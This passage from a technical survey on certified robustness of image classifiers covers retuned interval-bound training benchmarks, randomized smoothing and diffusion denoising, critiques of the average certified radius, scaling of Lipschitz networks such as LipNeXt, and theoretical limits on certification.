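| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP, earlier benchmark | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
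| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

Kaulen and colleagues found that their fronts beat nearly all earlier results for the same methods. SABR tends to be best for high clean accuracy at small radii, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, retuning MTL-IBP added about three points of certified accuracy and nearly four of clean accuracy. The retuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points ahead of AD-CERT in certified accuracy, with almost the same clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did not retune the distillation methods, which might gain as much from it.

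At 8/255, the methods have hardly improved since 2018. Retuned IBP comes within half a point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy, and all four methods in the study contribute to the combined front. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals extend about half a point on each side, so single runs can't establish such small differences. SortNet is well ahead at 8/255 but does poorly at the smaller radii.

Part of IBP's improvement came from keeping some weight, κ, on the clean loss for longer. Later papers had dropped the κ schedule as unnecessary, so newer methods had been compared with a weakened version of IBP.

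The published accuracies are probably also too high, because researchers commonly tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main study to keep the results comparable. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set instead, every front at 2/255 was worse, though having fewer training images may explain some of the drop.

Longer verification made little difference to these comparisons. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged and reduced MTL-IBP's verification time at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Reducing the number of training runs hurt the results more. For someone choosing a network, extra compute is therefore better used for tuning.

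### Training on noisy images

Smoothing requires a base classifier that can recognise noisy images. Gaussian training adds fresh noise to each training image, usually with the same σ as at certification, and minimises the ordinary cross-entropy. This increases the share of votes for the correct class without requiring any bound on the network's outputs.

Other methods try to make the vote more decisive:

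- SmoothAdv, from Salman and colleagues, attacks the smoothed classifier during training. It looks for one perturbation that lowers the correct class's average probability over m noisy copies, then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. With T attack steps, each image takes m(T + 1) forward and backward passes instead of m.
- Consistency training penalises differences between the network's predictions on two noisy copies of the same image. It also rewards confident predictions.
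- MACER increases an estimate of the certified radius directly, without an attack.
- CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images.

Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 in their critique of the average certified radius. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 samples. The last row shows a method they designed to exploit the average certified radius.

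| Training | Clean | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0.716 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0.757 |
| Focus on easy images | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0.760 |

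CAT-RS certifies nearly three times as many images at radius 1.5 as Gaussian training, but its clean accuracy is six points lower. This trade-off is separate from the one that comes with raising σ, since σ is the same in every row.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise. Placing a pretrained diffusion model before an ordinary classifier gives a base classifier that handles noise without further training. The diffusion model denoises each noisy copy at the step whose noise level matches σ, and the classifier labels the result. The smoothing theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together because it depends only on the final label.

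Running every noisy copy through the denoiser is slow. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) timed several of these systems on one A800 GPU. DDS, which removes the noise in a single step, took 232 seconds for 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image, or 23 milliseconds per copy. DensePure, which uses several denoising steps and can take a vote over repeated attempts, took 314 milliseconds per copy with five attempts. An ordinary noise-trained classifier took 0.8 milliseconds per copy.

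Lei and colleagues' method, rRCM, builds denoising into the classifier. They first train the classifier to give similar internal representations to versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, and different representations to different images. They then fine-tune it separately for each σ with a consistency loss. The base version, rRCM-B, needs only one pass of about 0.6 milliseconds per copy. rRCM-B-Deep is a larger version.

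The table gives ImageNet certified accuracy in percent. For the diffusion and rRCM rows, Lei and colleagues used 500 test images, a failure probability of 0.1% and the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Method | n | Seconds per image | Clean | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100,000 | 80 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 15.0 |
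| SmoothAdv | 100,000 | 80 | 67.0 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| DDS | 10,000 | 232 | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| DensePure, five attempts | 10,000 | 3,140 | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 14.0 |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 100,000 | 101 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 6 | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| rRCM-B | 100,000 | 53 | 76.8 | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 22.6 |

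Each row may combine several noise levels. Because of the ceiling on the radius, the results at radii 1.0 and 1.5 must use σ = 0.5 or 1.0, and those at 2.0 and 2.5 must use σ = 1.0.

The sample counts also differ, but using ten times as many samples improved rRCM-B by at most one point at any radius. DensePure takes over 13 times as long as DDS and does better only on clean accuracy and at radius 0.5. At larger radii, both diffusion systems do worse than SmoothAdv. One likely reason is that heavy noise hides much of the image, and the denoiser can fill the gaps with details that suggest the wrong class.

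At radius 0.5, DensePure has the highest result in the table, but it beats rRCM-B-Deep by only three images out of 500. At that sample size, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. At radius 1.0, the fixed σ = 0.5 classifier in the Dual Randomized Smoothing comparison reached 52.4%, very close to rRCM-B-Deep. At radii 1.5 and 2.0, rRCM-B-Deep leads both comparisons, with 40.0% and 32.6%. It ties with SmoothAdv at radius 2.5.

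### Raising the average by improving easy images

Progress on easy images raises the average certified radius far more than progress on hard ones. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) rises steeply as the correct class's vote share p approaches 100%, and an image the smoothed classifier gets wrong counts as zero. Suppose σ = 1 and the correct class gets 99% of the votes on one image and 45% on another. With unlimited samples, the average radius is 1.16. Raising the first share to 99.9% increases the average to 1.55, even if the second share falls to zero. Raising the second share to 55% instead corrects a wrong prediction but increases the average only to 1.23.

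Sun and colleagues found that training methods had shifted toward emphasizing easy images, those for which the correct class gets more than half the votes. They measured each image's influence on the weights by the length of its gradient. On average, an easy image had 0.45 times the influence of a hard one under Gaussian training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS.

They then built a method that explicitly favours easy images. After an initial period of Gaussian training, it discards images with low vote shares and, among the rest, samples those with larger estimated radii more often. For images that the network already classifies well, it also searches for noise that causes an error and has the same length as the sampled Gaussian noise. The method achieved the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested, but at σ = 0.5 it also had the lowest clean accuracy in the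 comparison.

Some of the gains were real, however. At σ = 0.5, discarding hard images without the other two changes raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.7% with Gaussian training to 49.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.4%. At σ = 1.0, the same change lowered clean accuracy by almost five points. The difference between these two cases is visible in certified accuracy at several radii but not in an average radius.

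The average certified radius has strongly influenced published claims. Sun and colleagues identified ten papers at major conferences from 2020 to 2024 that customised the base model and claimed the best results. Seven of them based the claim on this metric without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

For a fixed sample count and failure probability, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across all noise levels at each radius. To compare methods across sample counts, they recommend publishing the distribution of the correct class's vote share, measured with about 100,000 samples per image. If two models use the same σ and one has more images above every vote share from 50% to 100%, that model is better at any sample count. If neither model leads at every vote share, the choice depends on which radius the user needs.

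## What more parameters, data and training compute have bought

More training compute can be used for more parameters, more images or more passes over the same images. Most of the evidence on the effect of each comes from Lipschitz networks, where training takes nearly all the compute.

For a long time, adding parameters did little to raise certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues list an earlier Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters that certified 23.2% of Tiny ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, certified 29.0% with 75 million parameters. LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' own design, is the clearest case so far of greater size improving certified accuracy.

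### How LipNeXt makes large networks affordable

LipNeXt is the design that keeps its weights orthogonal through the optimiser, multiplying each weight matrix by exp(A) at every training step, with Aᵀ = −A. It shortens the series for the exponential according to the size of A, meaning the root of its summed squared entries:

| Size of A | What LipNeXt computes |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
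| 0.05 to 0.25 | the same plus A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | the same plus A³/6 and A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | the full exponential |

Multiplying the shortest version by its transpose shows how close to orthogonal it is:

(I − A + A²/2)(I + A + A²/2) = I + A⁴/4

At size 0.05 the extra term is at most 0.0000016, but it can only lengthen vectors, so the errors from thousands of steps add up instead of cancelling. LipNeXt therefore restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

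The other saving comes from replacing convolutions with shifts. Inside the network, an image is a grid of positions, each with a list of channel values. LipNeXt moves a sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down, while the remaining three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the grid re-enter at the opposite edge, so a shift only reorders numbers and preserves length exactly. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before each shift and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so different layers can move different combinations of features. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 53.6% with no shifts, because the network could not combine information from neighbouring positions, and 67.4% when every channel was shifted.

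Hu and colleagues also argue that a filter acting on each channel separately can preserve length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. A filter (a, b, c) that slides along a row preserves the length of every input only if it is perpendicular to each shifted copy of itself. After a shift of two positions only a and c overlap, so ac = 0. A shift of one position gives ab + bc = 0, so only one entry can be non-zero. They state the theorem for images of any size, but for a filter of width three this argument needs at least five positions. On a row of three with wrap-around, for example, (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length.

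The resulting network needs only ordinary matrix multiplications and shifts, which GPUs run quickly in 16-bit arithmetic. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which standard training software handles only at higher precision. LiResNet, an earlier residual network, occasionally overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic. The table gives ImageNet results and training times on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

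| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Certified at 1 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 5.3 | 14.2% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | – | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | – | – | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 21.1% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 22.4% | 41.2% |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per epoch. It is unclear how much of its lead over LiResNet comes from size, because the design also changed and there is no small LipNeXt trained on the full ImageNet. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters doubled the training time and added 1.3 points at radius 1. At radius 36/255, BRONet with generated images came within half a point of the larger LipNeXt, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

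Smoothing still certifies many more images at radius 1. The rRCM-B-Deep classifier certified 51.2% of images at that radius, but it needed 100,000 forward passes per image, compared with one for LipNeXt.

### Wider or deeper

Hu and colleagues also varied the width (the number of channels) and the depth separately, using 400 randomly selected ImageNet classes. Each LipNeXt layer holds two square matrices, so the parameter count is proportional to the depth and to the square of the width. Widening from 1,024 to 4,096 channels therefore multiplies the parameters by 16, while deepening from 32 to 128 layers multiplies them by only four. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1, with the results lined up by parameter count to make the comparison fairer.

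| Parameters | 32 layers, varying width | Width 2,048, varying depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% (width 1,024) | 22.4% (8 layers) |
| 128 million | 24.5% (width 1,456) | 24.7% (16 layers) |
| 256 million | 26.2% (width 2,048) | 26.2% (32 layers) |
| 512 million | 28.2% (width 2,896) | 26.9% (64 layers) |
| 1 billion | 30.0% (width 4,096) | 26.8% (128 layers) |

Up to 32 layers, using parameters for depth helps as much as using them for width. Beyond that, extra layers add almost nothing, while the gains from widening show no sign of levelling off.

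The last entry for depth is doubtful, though, because Hu and colleagues list the same 128-layer, 2,048-channel configuration at 28.9% in a separate comparison of billion-parameter networks. If that figure is right, going from 32 to 128 layers gained 2.7 points instead of 0.6. The networks in that comparison ranged from 8 very wide layers to 128 narrower ones, and all scored between 28.6% and 30.0%, so the exact shape matters less than the depth column suggests.

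### When a larger network overfits

On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, a larger LipNeXt did not help at every radius:

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
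| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns large margins around its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Accuracy at large radii falls first, because a test image can be on the right side of a badly placed boundary and still lie close to it. With generated images in the training set, the larger network did better at every radius. Quadrupling the parameters also raised accuracy at every radius on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet without extra data, although the gain on CIFAR-100 at 108/255 was only 0.4 points.

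Whether Lipschitz networks underfit or overfit seems to depend on how long they are trained. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, described the best ones as more prone to underfitting than overfitting. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a fully connected network of AOL layers for 3,000 epochs without random crops, flips or other augmentation. It certified almost every training image at radius 1, but did much worse on test images at every radius. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit its training images, and more parameters alone would not have closed the gap between training and test results.

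The 1-Lipschitz constraint doesn't prevent a network from generalising. By changing only the loss, Prach and Lampert trained one architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

### Five points per doubling of real images

To isolate the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run used the same compute. Each doubling of the training images added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. This figure is read off a plot rather than fitted, and the gains can't continue at this rate indefinitely. Together with results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, the trend looks like the middle of an S-shaped curve that starts at chance level and flattens towards 100%. More epochs on a fixed set of images also helped, but much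 less, and the gains shrank as training went on.

Prach and Lampert construct an extreme example of why robust classification needs so much more data than ordinary classification. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, each with 22 coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one further coordinate that is tiny. The label is an arbitrary function of the 22 large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny one also indicates the label. An ordinary classifier uses that sign and is always right. A small perturbation can erase the tiny coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for each of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations of the large ones. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and the classifier can only guess on the rest, so its expected accuracy is at most 50.6%.

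CIFAR-10 has a milder version of the same problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into directions ordered from most to least variance. The directions after the first 512 together hold only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% test accuracy using only those. Small perturbations can overwrite such faint signals, so a robust network has to rely on the stronger ones. The first 16 directions hold 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43% test accuracy.

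### Generated images

CIFAR-10 has a fixed set of real training images, so researchers generate more with diffusion models. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, tested this on four Lipschitz designs, with 70% generated and 30% real images in each epoch. Their largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 5.28 points, for SortNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Both networks in that comparison were trained without dropout, a common guard against overfitting. The gain was 2.06 points over the best SortNet trained only on real images, which did use dropout. On CIFAR-100, SortNet without dropout gained 8.08 points at the same radius, from 9.2% to 17.3%.

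Generated images also made longer training worthwhile. One of the four designs uses the orthogonal convolutions of *LOT* (2022). Training its largest version for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 67.6% to 69.1% with generated images. With real images only, accuracy stayed at about 64.5%.

Generating more than a million images brought little further gain in certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues say that certified accuracy rises monotonically with the number of generated images, but the results of Altstidl and colleagues do not support this. In their longest SortNet runs without dropout, training used each of a million generated images about 210 times, and using ten million images instead improved certified accuracy by only 0.02 points.

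Generated images appear to help much less than real ones. Going from 50,000 images to about a million is 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points at five points per doubling, but the LOT network gained fewer than five points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different networks, but the gap is large.

Some published gains from generated data draw on information outside the dataset. Prach and Lampert point out that *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, which reached 78.1% at 36/255, filtered its generated images with a model trained on 940 million images. LipNeXt's results with generated data use images from the same source. Altstidl and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 and did not filter its images this way.

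These findings don't necessarily hold for other certificates. Altstidl and colleagues found that a method that trains on interval bounds performed much worse when they added generated images to its training data. For smoothing, Prach and Lampert found that estimated robust accuracy kept improving well as they added generated data.

### Cheap and expensive layers end up close together

The choice of 1-Lipschitz layer has mattered less than the amount of data. In the 24-hour comparison by Prach and colleagues, SOC, CPL, AOL and Cayley layers finished within about five points of one another on CIFAR-10, even though they need very different amounts of compute to train. The differences are smaller still with generated data. Hu and colleagues list seven such networks with different layer types and 59 to 83 million parameters, and all have certified accuracy between 76.4% and 78.3% at a radius of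 36/255.

Memory and speed can therefore determine which layer to use. A Cayley layer stores a separate matrix for each frequency, so on 32 × 32 images its transformed weights take up over a hundred times as much memory as a 3 × 3 kernel, regardless of batch size. SOC applies its series to the images, and training has to store or recompute the result of each term, so its extra memory grows with the batch.

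Training time follows the same pattern. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) notes that larger batches reduce the share of training time spent on any computation that depends only on the weights.

### A scaling law for uncertified robustness

Nobody appears to have fitted a scaling law for certified accuracy, and Altstidl and colleagues left it to future work. There is one for adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and measured their loss under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. For perfect training images, their curve has the form

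loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and E the loss that remains however large N and D become. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and further terms account for the quality of the generated images.

The curve predicted losses well on two sets of generated images not used to fit it. It also indicated that the best earlier network was too large for its training compute. With the same compute, a network less than a third of its size did about one point better under attack. When the training images are good, the best way to use extra compute is to increase N and D at roughly the same rate.

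Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under attack using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their fit predicts a plateau near 90%, about the accuracy three team members achieved on the attacked images. Reaching that plateau would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times more. This extrapolates far beyond the fitted range and assumes unlimited images of perfect quality.

The table puts the trends on a common scale. The gains are not directly comparable, since the tasks, radii and starting points differ.

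| What doubles | Setting | Points gained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, by widening | LipNeXt, 400 ImageNet classes, radius 1 | 1.6 to 2.0 | five networks |
| Parameters, by widening | LipNeXt, all of ImageNet, radius 1 | 1.3 | two networks |
| Real images, same compute | CIFAR-10 subsets, radius 36/255 | about 5 | slope read off a plot |
| Epochs, real images only | large LOT and GloRo networks, CIFAR-10, radius 36/255 | −0.1 to 0.1 | one doubling for each network |
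| Epochs, with generated images | the same networks | 0.6 to 1.1 | one doubling for each network |
| Compute for adversarial training | CIFAR-10, uncertified, ℓ∞ 8/255 | about 0.5 on average | fitted curve, extrapolated |

Altstidl and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed or learning-rate schedule can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. They ran each configuration only once because a single round of their experiments took about 5,000 GPU-hours, so the smaller gains from longer training could be partly noise.

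## Limits that more compute does not remove

More compute cannot raise a certified radius above a proven limit unless it allows the use of a method that the theorem's assumptions don't cover, so those assumptions matter as much as the limit.

### How far apart the classes are

If two inputs with different labels are a distance D apart, the point halfway between them is within D/2 of both. A classifier gives that point only one label, so it cannot be correct throughout a radius of D/2 around both inputs.

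Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. The figures for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes) exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

| Dataset | Closest pair | Half that distance | Usual attack radius |
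|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 (1.3/255) |

On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255, so the distance between classes can't explain why SortNet certified only 40.4% of test images at that radius. On MNIST, the maximum radius of 0.4 in *Adaptive Certified Training* is slightly more than half the distance between the closest pair, which is the limit for certifying both images.

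Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. Suppose inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. A perturbation shorter than r leaves the input within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays correct. However, building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, including those missing from the training set.

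The closest pair doesn't show how many images a larger radius affects. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a given set of images when an attacker can move each one by up to ε. The method finds groups of images from different classes whose balls of radius ε share a point. An attacker can move every image in such a group to that point, so the classifier's probabilities of being right on them add up to at most 1. A linear program then finds the best average accuracy under these constraints. For three equally common images from different classes, it is 1/2 if every two balls overlap but all three share no point, and 1/3 if all three share a point.

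For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, the lowest possible error was zero at ℓ2 radii where the best certified models in a published leaderboard had errors of 60% (radius 1.0) and 80% (2.0) on CIFAR-10, and 27% (1.52) and 44% (2.0) on MNIST. The calculation can usually consider only overlapping pairs. At radius 3 on CIFAR-10, including the 3 million overlapping triples did not change the bound.

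A finite dataset may miss ambiguous images that would bring the classes closer together. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) accounts for such images by replacing each image in the dataset with a Gaussian distribution centered on it. The lowest possible error for two CIFAR-10 classes at an ℓ2 radius of 3 was then 25%, although this figure depends on the assumed width of the Gaussians.

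In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. They start from the uncertainty in labels, as for a photograph that could show a cat or the back of a dog. They then spread each label over the ball around its image and measure how much the classes overlap. The published results they compare this ceiling with appear to be for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. If so, the ceiling is doubtful, because Salman and colleagues had already certified 68.2% accuracy at that radius with smoothing.

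Even if a robust classifier exists, training may need far too much data to find it. Prach and Lampert prove that if some classifier is perfect at an ℓ∞ radius of δ, then 37⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough to reach 99% accuracy at radius δ/2. For MNIST, with d = 784 and δ = 0.1, that is 37 × 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. Their extreme example shows that some problems do need exponentially many. Real images are easier, but CIFAR-10 has a similar weakness. When Prach and Lampert kept only the 16 directions with the most variance and the low-variance directions from the 513th on, an ordinary network still reached 86% test accuracy, but a robust one reached only 35%. Training longer on the same images cannot add the missing information, so more data is needed.

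### Smoothing in ℓ∞

For a fixed vote share, the ℓ2 radius from Gaussian smoothing does not depend on the number of coordinates d, but converting it to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √d. Three papers from 2020 give strong evidence that no other noise distribution avoids this loss.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, need only one badly behaved base classifier for their proof. It adds up all the coordinates and outputs A if the sum is below a threshold. If the noise in each coordinate is independent with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d. With Gaussian noise and 97.7% of the votes for A, the threshold is 2σ√d above the sum at x. Raising every coordinate by t raises the sum by td, which reaches the threshold at

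t = 2σ/√d

In randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, a certificate that uses only the vote over noisy copies of an input cannot give an ℓ∞ radius larger than the certified ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. An attacker can shift every coordinate by the same amount, and the sum of these shifts grows in proportion to d. The sum of the noise typically grows only as √d, because independent noise partly cancels, so the attacker's advantage grows as √d. For an ℓp norm with p above 2, the same argument replaces √d with d^(1/2 − 1/p).

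Kumar and colleagues bound the radius for other symmetric noise with the same σ using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. With two classes and vote share p, the ℓ∞ radius is at most σ/√(2(1 − p)d). At a 99% vote share this is 7.1σ/√d, compared with 2.3σ/√d for Gaussian noise. Changing the noise could therefore increase the radius at this vote share by a factor of about three at most, and the radius would still shrink as 1/√d.

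Uniform noise in a cube does even worse, although the cube has the same shape as an ℓ∞ ball. The certified radius is below 2√3σ/d even if the vote is unanimous. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this bound is about 0.14/255.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the noise is independent across coordinates. If a noise distribution certifies a radius ε for every base classifier, then shifting the distribution by any allowed perturbation must leave it almost unchanged. Otherwise, the shift could change the vote of some base classifier. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains many perpendicular shifts of length ε√d, and the noise must be large enough to mask each of them. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels.

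Their theorem establishes how the noise has to grow, but its constant is small. To certify a radius of 8/255 whenever the top class leads by more than 50 percentage points, the theorem requires a typical noise level of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet. Gaussian smoothing needs about 30 times as much, 2.6 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that class probabilities alone cannot give useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much above the order of 1/√d, even if the noise distribution varies from input to input. Changing the noise can still help in other norms, such as ℓ1, which measures a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes. At an ℓ1 radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, uniform noise certified 42% of images and Laplace noise 26%.

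Higher resolution need not shrink the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, and this can offset the growth of √d. Blum and colleagues warn that the required noise will eventually dominate the image. It will dominate individual pixels, but averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. This works only if the extra pixels mostly repeat what their neighbours contain. If the class depends on fine detail, the extra noise erases that detail.

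These results are no reason to avoid ℓ2 smoothing for large images. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a 1/√d limit for ℓ2 too, based on a bound by Wu and colleagues. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is about σ√d, so d cancels and the limit is about 5σ, which is above the 3.81σ that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify.

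### Relaxing one neuron at a time

Optimising the slopes of linear bounds can improve a certificate only up to a point. In the two-neuron example, the margin is 1 − h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Consider these values:

x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0, h₁ = h₂ = 1.5ε

In an example with two neurons, the triangle relaxation allows a pair of outputs that gives a margin of 1 − 3ε. No real input produces this pair, since both neurons would output ε at the x where the relaxation allows it, but a method that relaxes each neuron separately can't rule it out. Such a method therefore never certifies a radius above 0.333, however long it runs, although the true radius is 0.5.

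*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, also by Salman and colleagues, proves more generally that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than the linear program with all the triangle inequalities, given the same limits on each ReLU's input. They then solved that program exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. Most of the gap between the certified bounds and the bounds from attacks remained. If better slopes have stopped improving a bound and attacks still fail, it makes more sense to split neurons or relax several together than to keep optimising the slopes.

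SDP-CROWN (2025) and the 2026 cone relaxation of Maleki and colleagues get past this barrier by linking neurons. But linking neurons still doesn't make a convex relaxation exact, as a network with one input shows:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), margin = 0.25 − h₁ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

One of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, and the margin is 0.25 for every x. The best a convex relaxation can do for the first layer is to pass on the smallest convex set that contains every possible pair (h₁, h₂). For x between −ε and ε, this set contains (ε, 0) and (0, ε), so it also contains their midpoint (ε/2, ε/2). The margin at that midpoint is 0.25 − ε/2, so even this relaxation certifies only radii below 0.5, although the true radius is infinite.

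Treating both layers together would solve this example, but the same problem can occur in a deeper network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that convex relaxations remain incomplete even when they treat any fixed number of neurons and layers together as precisely as possible. Splitting the input region into suitable convex pieces removes this limit, and in the example one split at x = 0 is enough.

### What intervals cannot represent

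Interval bound propagation (IBP) has a further limit that neither training nor a larger network can remove. If a ReLU network computes |x| exactly near zero, then for small a, the network's true maximum on the interval from −a to a is a, but IBP gives an upper bound of at least 2a.

This follows from how far each neuron's IBP limits lie from its value at x = 0. The neuron's upward room is the distance to its upper limit, and its downward room is the distance to its lower limit. For the input, each room on the whole interval equals the sum of that room on the left and right halves. Linear layers add and rescale the rooms, so each room on the whole interval is never smaller than the sum for the two halves. ReLU preserves this relation too, as long as a is small enough that neurons that are positive at zero stay positive. Since |x| rises by a on each half, its upward room on the whole interval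 is at least 2a.

A network with margin c − |x| has a true radius of c. If c is small enough for the argument to apply, IBP certifies at most c/2. Linear bounds may do better because they track how the neurons depend on x.

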